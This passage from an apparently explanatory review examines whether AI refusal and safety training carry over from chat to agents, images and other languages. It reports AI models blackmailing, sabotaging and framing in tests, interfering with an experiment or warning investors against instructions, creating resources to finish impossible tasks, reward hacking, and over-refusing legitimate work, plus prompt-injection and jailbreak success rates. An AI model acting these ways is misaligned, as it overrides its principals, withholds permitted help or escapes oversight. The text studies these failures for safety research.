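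Training on near-copies also made the tests less informative, because it reduced misconduct on them but not in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had trained two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from those examples it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. A developer who adds agent tasks to the training data therefore needs to test on a different kind of task.

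### Tools that the model did not need

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the tasks that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning on harmlessness. In most of these, the user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak, and the system prompt is short or absent. The team left the user's message alone but wrote longer, more varied system prompts and added definitions of tools that were never useful for answering.

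Models trained on a mix that included the new tasks improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that adding these tasks "substantially reduced" misconduct, but in their results they call the effect a "small but significant" improvement. The second description is safer because their result is a difference in how quickly models improved.

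The experiment also can't show that the tools were responsible, because the system prompts changed at the same time. Some of the new prompts described a situation that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request, and that alone may have taught the model to refuse more firmly. These are the only examples in the study that resemble ordinary refusal training, but the team did not report whether the trained models refused more harmful requests when they had tools.

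### Conduct and refusal can come apart

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, treat the two kinds of failure separately. In one of their fictional scenarios, a founder is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000. He asks GPT-5.5, running on his laptop, to send investors a notice with a figure his lawyer has not approved, and later to remove the payment from a spreadsheet. In one run the model did both and refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another it refused to send the notice. In a third it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and then warned the investors even though he had told it to stop.

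That last run was a failure to refuse followed by an unauthorised act. Training that makes an agent more likely to act on its ethical judgement might reduce failures to refuse while making unauthorised acts more common. Anthropic has applied its new methods to every Claude model since Opus 4.5, and none of these models misbehaved in the original tests. But Lynch and colleagues also wrote a scenario in which an AI company goes ahead with an experiment that the model has objected to. Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in eight and Opus 4.7 in two, and the models told the team each time. The researchers had refined this scenario partly against Opus 4.5, so the rates are not a fair ranking, but they do show that a perfect score on the old tests did not carry over to every new situation.

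### Refusal training with and without tools

*Before Retrieval Begins* tested the effect of training models to refuse, using only 80 plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary answers to harmless instructions. Afterwards, three models fetched fewer pages for harmful requests but still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of harmless ones, so they had not simply stopped using the tool. Based on the models' rates in the study's main test, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Hermes-3 would still fetch the page for almost 30% of harmful requests, and Llama 3.1 8B for about half.

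The same training failed in the other four models. Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped fetching pages for harmless requests, and Llama 3.2 3B did so less often (80.7%). Qwen2.5-7B repeated the same tool-call text over and over. Every model was trained with the same recipe, so different settings might have worked for some of them. But a developer could not have predicted from the data alone which models would learn to refuse selectively.

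Other researchers train directly on agent tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviews several such methods. One, AgentAlign, combines refusals of harmful agent tasks with complete multi-step solutions to harmless ones. Another lets agents practise in an isolated environment, where they learn to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. The method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also uses tasks that an agent can complete either safely or unsafely, and a judge model compares pairs of runs. The harmless tasks serve the same purpose as the harmless half of a chat safety set. Without them, an agent could learn that tool calls in general are risky.

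Most of this work concerns agents whose tools have names and clearly labelled inputs. The methods may transfer poorly to agents that control a computer through its graphical interface, because the position of a click on a screen doesn't show what the click will do, which makes it harder to mark as safe or unsafe than a call to a payment tool.

It may be possible to close part of the gap without more training. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that vision-language models refused fewer harmful requests on three benchmarks when they used tools. Repeating the user's request and image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals without retraining, so part of the failure probably came from the original request becoming less prominent as tool results piled up. The paper still recommends training models to refuse while they use tools.

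### When earlier training has taught bad behaviour

Chat training seems to carry over less well when it has to undo misbehaviour a model has already learned. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments on reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learned to do this also began to misbehave in other ways. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced the misconduct to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests with agents. The 70% figure comes from the worst of several tests.

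Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern. They first trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which makes a model give harmful or extreme answers to unrelated questions. Further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat nearly eliminated these answers under ordinary prompts. When they used the system prompt to ask for answers formatted as code, the bad answers were ten times as common, but made up only 0.41% of the total.

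The effect was much larger when the training set mixed insecure code with harmless chat. When insecure code made up 20% of the set, GPT-4o gave bad answers 22.3% of the time when asked to reply in the form of code, and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise. The model had apparently learned to behave badly only in contexts that looked like programming, so an ordinary chat test would have missed almost all of the bad behavior.

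These results don't contradict the success of Anthropic's advice data. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about Claude 4, their examples filled a gap in its training, whereas the safety training in the reward-hacking experiments had to overcome behaviour that other training had rewarded. The data also differed, because the advice had been carefully rewritten to explain its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages reward hacking. Developers may do better to prevent the problem during that training. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the broader misconduct by 75% to 90% by telling the model during training that the exploits were allowed, so it did not learn to associate them with being a bad assistant.

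### English refusals in 12 European languages

Language experiments can test carry-over more cleanly, because researchers can translate the same kind of example and count refusals directly. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) generated harmful questions in 12 European languages and paired each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used direct preference optimization to train two sizes of Llama 3.1 to prefer the refusal. They started from versions of both models whose refusal direction other developers had removed, so that existing refusals would not hide the effect of the new training.

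The table gives the average attack success rate for two groups of languages. The higher-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Version | Training examples | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
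| Original model | – | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusal removed | – | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Trained on English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on the six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Trained on all 12 equally | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Trained on all except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Training on English examples alone prevented most of the harmful answers in other languages. But the 70B model trained this way still gave harmful answers to 13.5% of the Slovak questions and 19.8% of the Slovenian ones, compared with 0.05% of the English ones. Training on all 12 languages reduced the rate to 0.7% in Slovak and 1.5% in Slovenian.

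Averaged over all 12 languages, the small model's rate was lower after English-only training (2.5%) than after balanced training (3.5%). Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced data gave the lowest rates for both model sizes, but their figures show this only for the larger model.

One reason may be that the small model often refused in the wrong language. After English-only training, it answered 23% of the Slovak questions in Slovak, down from 74%. It may have learned a stock refusal that it could give to questions in any language. Such a refusal counts as safe but is of little use to someone who can't read it. The 70B model almost always replied in the language of the question.

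The balanced set was also 12 times as large as the English one, so some of its advantage in the 70B model could come from having more examples. The team did not separate the effects of language mix and number of examples in that model, but they did train the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples in each. Refusal seems to carry over much more easily from English to other languages than the other way around. After English training, the model gave harmful answers to an average of 2.5% of questions across the 12 languages, compared with 20.8% after Latvian training. English training even did slightly better than Latvian training on the Latvian questions (6.2% against 8.1%), while the Latvian-trained model still gave harmful answers to 35% of the English questions.

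Meta had safety-trained all these models before anyone removed the refusal direction. Removing one direction may leave other traces of that training, and a few thousand English examples could then reactivate refusals in Slovak instead of teaching them for the first time. The results may therefore overstate how far English data would carry over in a model without earlier safety training. The lower-resource languages here also have far more text available than Zulu or Yoruba.

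### English-only training in two more models

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, studied what allows refusal to transfer between languages. They located neurons that contribute to refusal and traced the links between them from one layer to the next, calling these chains safety pathways. A small part of the English pathway also served other languages. When they replaced the shared part's activity with its average on harmless requests, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful responses to translated AdvBench requests rose from 31% to 53%. Doing the same to a random set of neurons barely changed the rate.

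They then fine-tuned only the parameters in the English pathway, less than 1% of each model, either on English refusals alone or on English refusals plus translations. The table gives the ASR averaged over languages.

| Model | Training data | Translated AdvBench | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | English only | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | English and translations | 0.2% | 2.3% |
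| Qwen3-8B | English only | 5.9% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | English and translations | 1.8% | 8.3% |

English-only training was nearly enough for Gemma, but after it, Qwen gave harmful answers to almost a quarter of the MultiJail requests. The two models are about the same size and received the same kind of data, so the difference must come from something they had learned before. It's unclear whether the training helped Qwen at all, because the paper gives its rate of harmful answers before this training as 15.2% in one place and 28.1% in another.

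Fine-tuning all of Qwen's parameters gave a MultiJail rate of 24.5%, about three times the rate with the pathway method. For Gemma, a common method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, matched the pathway method on a wider set of languages, with a rate of 2.5%. Miao and colleagues conclude that carry-over depends on where training changes a model. But the ordinary methods also used a higher learning rate and five passes through the data instead of three, which could account for some of the difference for Qwen.

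In another test, the researchers left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data. On MultiJail, the model's average rate in the omitted languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, with the smallest proportional improvements in Afrikaans and Bengali. The Bengali rate fell from 13.0% to 7.3%, but elsewhere the paper lists the untrained model's Bengali rate as 20.3% rather than 13.0%. That discrepancy is larger than the measured improvement, so only the general direction of these results is reliable.

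### When chat or English data is enough

Chat or English data can be enough if the model already recognises the harm on the new surface and no other training has taught it to behave badly there. This would fit measurements inside models, which suggest that recognition of harm carries over further than refusal does. English examples could then strengthen a link between recognition and refusal that other languages share. But none of these studies tested whether recognition measured before training predicts which models improve. Larger models don't always improve more either, since English-only training left a larger gap in the 70B Llama than in the 8B one. For now, a developer has to test each model on each surface and add examples from that surface where the gap remains.

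More refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so Miao and colleagues tested for this with XSTest. Over-refusal fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen, the model that had needed the translations most. XSTest is in English, so it doesn't measure whether Qwen became too cautious in the other languages. They also found almost no refusals on multilingual general-knowledge questions, but such questions rarely sound dangerous.

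Krasnodębska and colleagues trained only on harmful questions, always with a refusal as the preferred answer. They did not test for over-refusal, but they did ask the models to do small everyday tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B model's average correctness score on these tasks, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after English-only training and to 1.71 after training on balanced data. Some of those failures may have been refusals of harmless requests or replies in the wrong language. The model's multiple-choice scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop in correctness.

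The mix of safety examples affects over-refusal as much as their number does. When Shayegani and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests for locations in images, over-refusal rose much more when all the safety data took that form than when the data included a mix of forms. Kutasov and colleagues' main tests don't measure over-refusal, so it is unknown whether, or how much, it rose as Claude's conduct improved.

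## Regression, or a failure that was there before

A developer who finds that a new model carries out harmful browser tasks needs to know whether earlier models refused them. If they did, the new model has regressed. If they also complied, the failure is older and earlier tests missed it.

### Two models on two surfaces

The developer can find out whether a failure is a regression or was there before by giving both models the same matched requests on an old surface, such as chat, and a new one, such as a browser. This produces four attack success rates (ASRs), one for each model on each surface.

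| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | a | b |
| Browser | c | d |

A regression is a rise along a row. The newer model has regressed in chat if b is higher than a, and in the browser if d is higher than c. A coverage gap is a large rise down both columns, with c well above a and d well above b. The difference (d − b) − (c − a) measures how much the gap between chat and the browser grew from the older model to the newer one. Some invented rates illustrate how to read the results.

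| Older model, chat and browser | Newer model, chat and browser | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 30% | 2%, 30% | The browser failure was already there |
| 2%, 5% | 2%, 30% | Regression in the browser only |
| 2%, 30% | 12%, 40% | Regression on both surfaces, on top of an old gap |

An older model that completed only 5% of harmful browser tasks may have refused the rest, or it may have lacked the skill to finish them. Testing it on harmless versions of the tasks can help show which. If it lacked the skill, the newer model has still regressed by definition, but it has not lost any safe behaviour. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are an example of this on encoded text. Incoherent replies in rare languages can also be mistaken for safe behaviour.

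Even a complete table doesn't identify the cause. Suppose a developer teaches both models to refuse harmful browser tasks, then erodes that refusal in a later stage of each model's training. Both will fail equally in the browser, as they would if they had never been taught to refuse. Determining whether the refusal was lost or never taught requires versions saved between the stages, like those of Olmo 3.

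A model can also regress without erosion if its developer leaves out training that the previous model received. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz sees some backsliding from Opus 4.7 on computer use and prompt injection, and thinks Anthropic probably removed related training to avoid encouraging dishonesty. If he is right, Opus 4.8 had a coverage gap that Opus 4.7 did not.

### Claude models from one release to the next

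The table below shows the February figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The chat and computer requests are not matched, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons within a column.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to single chat messages | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Malicious computer tasks not refused | 11.6% | 11.7% |

Neither row shows a change between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The computer results are consistent with 198 refusals in 224 attempts for Opus 4.5 and 197 in 223 for Opus 4.6. The two models also gave similar results in the graphical-interface pilot, and Anthropic concluded that the gap was not new. Anthropic did not publish the pilot's rates, so "similar" could hide a moderate difference, but nothing here suggests a regression in refusal.

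Two models can also look alike because a test is too hard to separate them. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests without extended thinking, an automated attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 28.6% of computer-use scenarios against Opus 4.5 and 7.1% against Opus 4.6. A stronger attacker succeeded in 85.7% against both. When the stronger attacker had only one attempt, it succeeded in 35.4% against Opus 4.5 and 20.0% against Opus 4.6.

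The same two models show a regression in a different behaviour, taking risky steps without asking. When Anthropic altered some computer tasks so that the model could not complete them as intended, Opus 4.6 used workarounds more often than earlier models and, unlike them, continued when the system prompt discouraged it. When asked to tag an issue in a code repository that did not exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. In coding tests, however, it was more careful than Opus 4.5 to avoid destructive actions. Greater skill may explain some of the increase in workarounds, because a model can use only the workarounds it finds.

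A regression can also happen on the old surface. Anthropic's September figures for Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 show one in chat.

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to single chat messages | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Malicious computer tasks not refused | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The difference between the surfaces fell from 11.4 points to 9.0, but only because chat got worse. A developer who tracked only the difference would mistake this for progress. Much of the weakness in chat concerned illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic deliberately scores such replies strictly. With the Claude app's system prompt, the regression disappeared and both generations gave harmless replies about 99.5% of the time.

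Whether a model appears to have regressed also depends on which older model it is compared with. Mythos 5.1 refused the same share of computer tasks as Mythos 5, but a share eight percentage points lower than Opus 5. Opus 5 belongs to a different line of models, and its figure averages runs with and without thinking, while the Mythos figures come only from runs with thinking.

Comparing scores from different system cards can suggest a regression that never happened. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) gives that model a refusal rate of 99.38% on malicious computer tasks. Sonnet 5 later scored 84.7%, but Sonnet 4.6 itself scored 84.8% in the May card, so the fall came from a change in the test, the scoring or the set-up. The 99.38% figure is also odd because Anthropic writes that Sonnet 4.6 refused all but one request, and a single failure gives that rate only with about 161 scored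 attempts, not the 224 in the description.

A newer model can also get worse by refusing too much. In Claude Code without extra instructions, Sonnet 4.6 refused 79.3% of malicious requests, up from 63.1% for Sonnet 4.5, but its success rate on legitimate requests fell from 96.6% to 88.5%. Anthropic describes the same tradeoff in Sonnet 5, which refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

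### Three generations of one open model

*The Uncontrolled Variable* compares three generations of Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models on an old surface, text alone, and a new one, the same text with a blank white image attached. Zhang and colleagues used the same requests and judge throughout.

| Model, oldest first | Borderline harmless requests refused, text | The same, with blank image | ASR, text | ASR, with blank image |
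|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72% | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% | 82% | 2% | 1% |

Between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, over-refusal rose by 17 points with text alone and by 44 points with an image, so 27 points of the regression are tied to the image. The attack success rate did not clearly change. Qwen3-VL therefore became less useful with images without becoming measurably less safe.

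Qwen3-VL, however, is only two points worse than Qwen2-VL with an image, and 18 points better in text. Qwen2-VL, the oldest model, already refused so many harmless requests without an image that adding one could cause few more refusals. A developer who compared only these two models, and only with images, would see almost no change and miss that images make Qwen3-VL refuse more harmless requests.

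This comparison can't show what caused the change, because Alibaba may have changed the vision encoder, the pretraining data and the safety training at the same time. Zhang and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL-8B for closer study because it had shown a large effect in an earlier scan of five models. The attack success rates with text alone were already so low that adding an image could hardly have reduced them further.

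### The same language or agent test on successive models

The cleanest comparison for languages is an old one, in which Deng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 the same MultiJail prompts. The two models had about the same rate of harmful replies in English. Both did much worse in low-resource languages, but GPT-4's rate there was about a third lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The gap between languages therefore existed before GPT-4 and was somewhat narrower in that model. Comparisons of more recent models that use the same multilingual test and the same judge are hard to find.

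In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested many models as agents on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose. A safe agent checks the records and asks the user instead of guessing.

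| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.77 | 2.60 |
| GPT-5 | 2.62 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.51 | 2.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 2.49 |

Safety improved greatly with GPT-5 and then fell by 0.22 over two releases. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were equally helpful, so GPT-5 did not score higher on safety merely because it was less able to do the tasks. But the drop is small, the scores have no margins of error, and the judge was Qwen3 32B, which scored only about 1.7 for safety as an agent. There are also no chat results for comparison, so it is unclear whether the decline was specific to agents.

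None of the open-weight models in the same comparison scored above 1.8 for safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut suggests that their developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agent tasks, which would make the low scores a coverage gap.

### Later training that weakens refusal

Researchers demonstrate erosion by taking a model that refuses, training it on something else and testing whether it still refuses. Qi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* According to Plaut's summary, fine-tuning on adversarial examples removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, and even harmless data weakened safety to a lesser extent. Later studies examined which harmless examples are most likely to weaken safety and found that training on written-out reasoning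 can make the problem worse.

A plausible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data rewards answering but never rewards refusing. Each update changes weights that refusal may also depend on, and no examples in the data correct for this. Machine learning researchers call the general problem catastrophic forgetting. If this explanation is right, even harmless data can weaken refusal when it includes no examples of refusing.

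*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to be a better agent could also weaken its safety. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that training search agents to be helpful could make them less safe, even without adversarial data. Both studies tested harmful requests, so their findings are directly relevant to refusal.

Erosion can also spread between languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), cited by Ifebi and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on harmless text in a low-resource language was enough to make a model comply with harmful requests. Poppi and colleagues (2025), cited in the same paper, found that a loss of safety carries over from one language to others through changes in only about 20% of a model's parameters. If refusal relies partly on the same mechanisms in different languages, English training can strengthen refusal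 in Slovak, but careless training in one language can also weaken refusal in the rest.

Ifebi and colleagues' own measurements suggest that most failures in low-resource languages have a different cause. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure and length, then trained simple classifiers on the activations of three small models. In the three better-resourced tiers of languages, the classifiers separated the pairs with an AUC of at least 0.85, even in languages where the models often complied with harmful requests. As in Aziz and colleagues' study, the models detected the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers performed close to chance in the later layers.

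The models still refused most English requests, so later training had not destroyed refusal in general. A coverage gap is the simpler explanation. But measurements of a finished model can't rule out that a weak link between Swahili requests and refusal once existed and later disappeared.

### Safety training that survived

Plaut expected later helpfulness training to erode safety in agents, but mostly did not find this. The experiment used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They began with poor safety scores on ToolEmu, so Plaut trained them first to be safe and then to be helpful.

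The training data came from 3,888 runs, in which 27 model versions each attempted all 144 tasks. Direct preference optimization used pairs of runs on the same task with scores at least two points apart. Plaut randomly split the tasks into halves for training and testing, using three different splits. Two judge models scored the runs, and Plaut always tested a model with the judge that had not supplied its training scores. This makes it less likely that the models had simply learned one judge's preferences.

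The main result is the share of the safety gain that survived:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Suppose a model scores 1.2 after helpfulness training only, 2.7 after safety training only and 2.46 after both. Its persistence is (2.46 − 1.2) / (2.7 − 1.2), or 84%. The average across the four models was also 84%. The table gives results for two strengths of training, set by β. A lower β lets training move the model further from its starting point.

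| Model | Persistence, β = 0.05 | Persistence, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% |
| Phi 4 | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | 105% |

When safety training came second, by contrast, only 11% of the earlier gain in helpfulness remained at the lower β and 4% at the higher one. Across all the set-ups, models that became safer also became less helpful, even though the training data included runs that scored well on both.

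The helpfulness training may have been too weak to displace anything. Plaut doubts this but hasn't ruled it out. The limit on how far each stage could move the model can't explain the result by itself, because the same limit applied to the safety stage, which changed the models a great deal. The kind of safety involved may matter more. An agent that notices a missing dose and offers the user clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, so later training puts little pressure on that habit. The pressure is much stronger on an agent that refuses outright, which usually scores 0 for helpfulness.

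Plaut's result therefore doesn't contradict the erosion studies, and Plaut doesn't claim that it does. Those studies measured refusal of harmful requests, while most ToolEmu tasks call for care, not refusal. The experiment shows that erosion is not inevitable, but it covers only one benchmark, one training method and small models.

### How both causes can meet in one model

A developer who turns a chat model into an agent could easily run into both problems. The chat model learned to refuse harmful requests from text, and only some of that refusal carries over to tool use. The developer then trains it on thousands of harmless tool tasks. This makes the model better at using tools, but it may also weaken refusal in both chat and tool use.

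In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful agent tasks, a model refuses 60 before agent training and, for lack of skill, completes only 10 of the other 40. After the training, it refuses 40 and completes 54 of the other 60, so harmful completions rise by 44. If it had gained the same skill but still refused 60 tasks, it would have completed 90% of the other 40, or 36. Greater skill therefore accounts for 26 of the extra completions, and the loss of refusals for the other 18. If the model refused 95 of the matched requests in chat before the agent training, then a gap of 35 refusals between chat and agent tasks existed before that training.

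To calculate this, the developer needs the model version from before the agent training, matched chat requests, and counts of both refusals and completions.

The two problems may also make each other worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Gulati and Raval, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), in which tests with images revealed substantially more damage from fine-tuning than text-only tests of the same model. One possible reason is that refusal had only partly carried over to images, so it was closer to failing there before fine-tuning. A developer who checks for this damage only in text chat could therefore underestimate it.

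### Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

Coverage gaps resemble a much broader failure that Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argued that AI capabilities generalize further than alignment. A system that becomes good at many tasks acquires general skills, such as predicting events and making plans, that also work on tasks outside its training. Mistakes in these skills tend to be corrected because they lead to failed predictions and plans. Nothing comparable corrects a system's goals, since it can predict and plan equally well in pursuit of the wrong goal. Soares therefore expected that good behaviour seen in training would not hold once a system's abilities grew rapidly.

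His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. The resulting intelligence has taken people to the moon, where selection never tested anyone, but people also use contraception to have fewer children. Quintin Pope objected in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that natural selection could not directly shape what people learned during their lives, whereas AI developers train a model's behaviour directly.

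In the strongest reply, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argued that we should expect the opposite because it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. A model trained on a lot of text about what people value could apply those values in situations where it can't yet act competently.

The evidence on refusal partly supports both Soares and Millidge. In browsers, the ability to do a task often carried over when the refusal did not, as Soares would expect. Measurements inside models suggest that recognition of harm carries over fairly well, which fits Millidge's premise. But Millidge's conclusion also requires models to act on that recognition, and models that recognise harm often comply anyway.

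If a strong version of Soares's claim were true, the gap would also widen as models become more capable, but in Anthropic's computer-use tests it has gone up and down. Developers have also narrowed some gaps with little data. For example, *Teaching Claude Why* narrowed the gap for misconduct by training on chat advice alone.

None of this tests the part of the argument that worries Soares most, about systems that pursue their own goals after a jump in ability that may come too quickly for anyone to add the missing examples. A model that helps a malicious user has followed an instruction, which is little evidence of what it would pursue by itself. Plaut's experiment is no closer to that situation, because it tested whether safety lasts through more training on the same kind of task, not whether it extends to a new kind.

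### Why the cause matters for repair

A developer can catch a regression by running old tests on every new model. If saved versions show that refusal fell during a particular training stage, the developer can add refusals to that stage's data or change its objective. If the older model avoided harm only because it couldn't do the task, restoring its training data won't help, because it never learned to refuse either.

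Old tests are much less useful for finding coverage gaps, because nobody wrote them for the new surface. Even a test on the right surface can miss the problem. In its first set of scores, Sonnet 4.6 refused almost all malicious computer tasks, up from 86.1% for Sonnet 4.5. But in a small pilot using graphical interfaces, Anthropic found that it did simple spreadsheet work for clearly criminal businesses, including organ theft and human trafficking. It would refuse the same work outside a graphical interface. It also refused some harmless requests for weak reasons, such as a request to open a company's personnel files with a password the user had supplied. Making it more likely to refuse in general would have increased these unnecessary refusals.

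A repair can also move the harm to behavior the test doesn't measure. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Mistral 7B fetched a web page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, by far the lowest rate of seven models, so a developer who counted only tool calls would have ranked it safest. But it often answered from memory instead, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful overall, the third-highest rate.

When a new test reveals a failure, the developer should also run the test on older models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5 in the graphical-interface pilot. Otherwise the developer may look for the cause in the latest training when older models already had the same failure.
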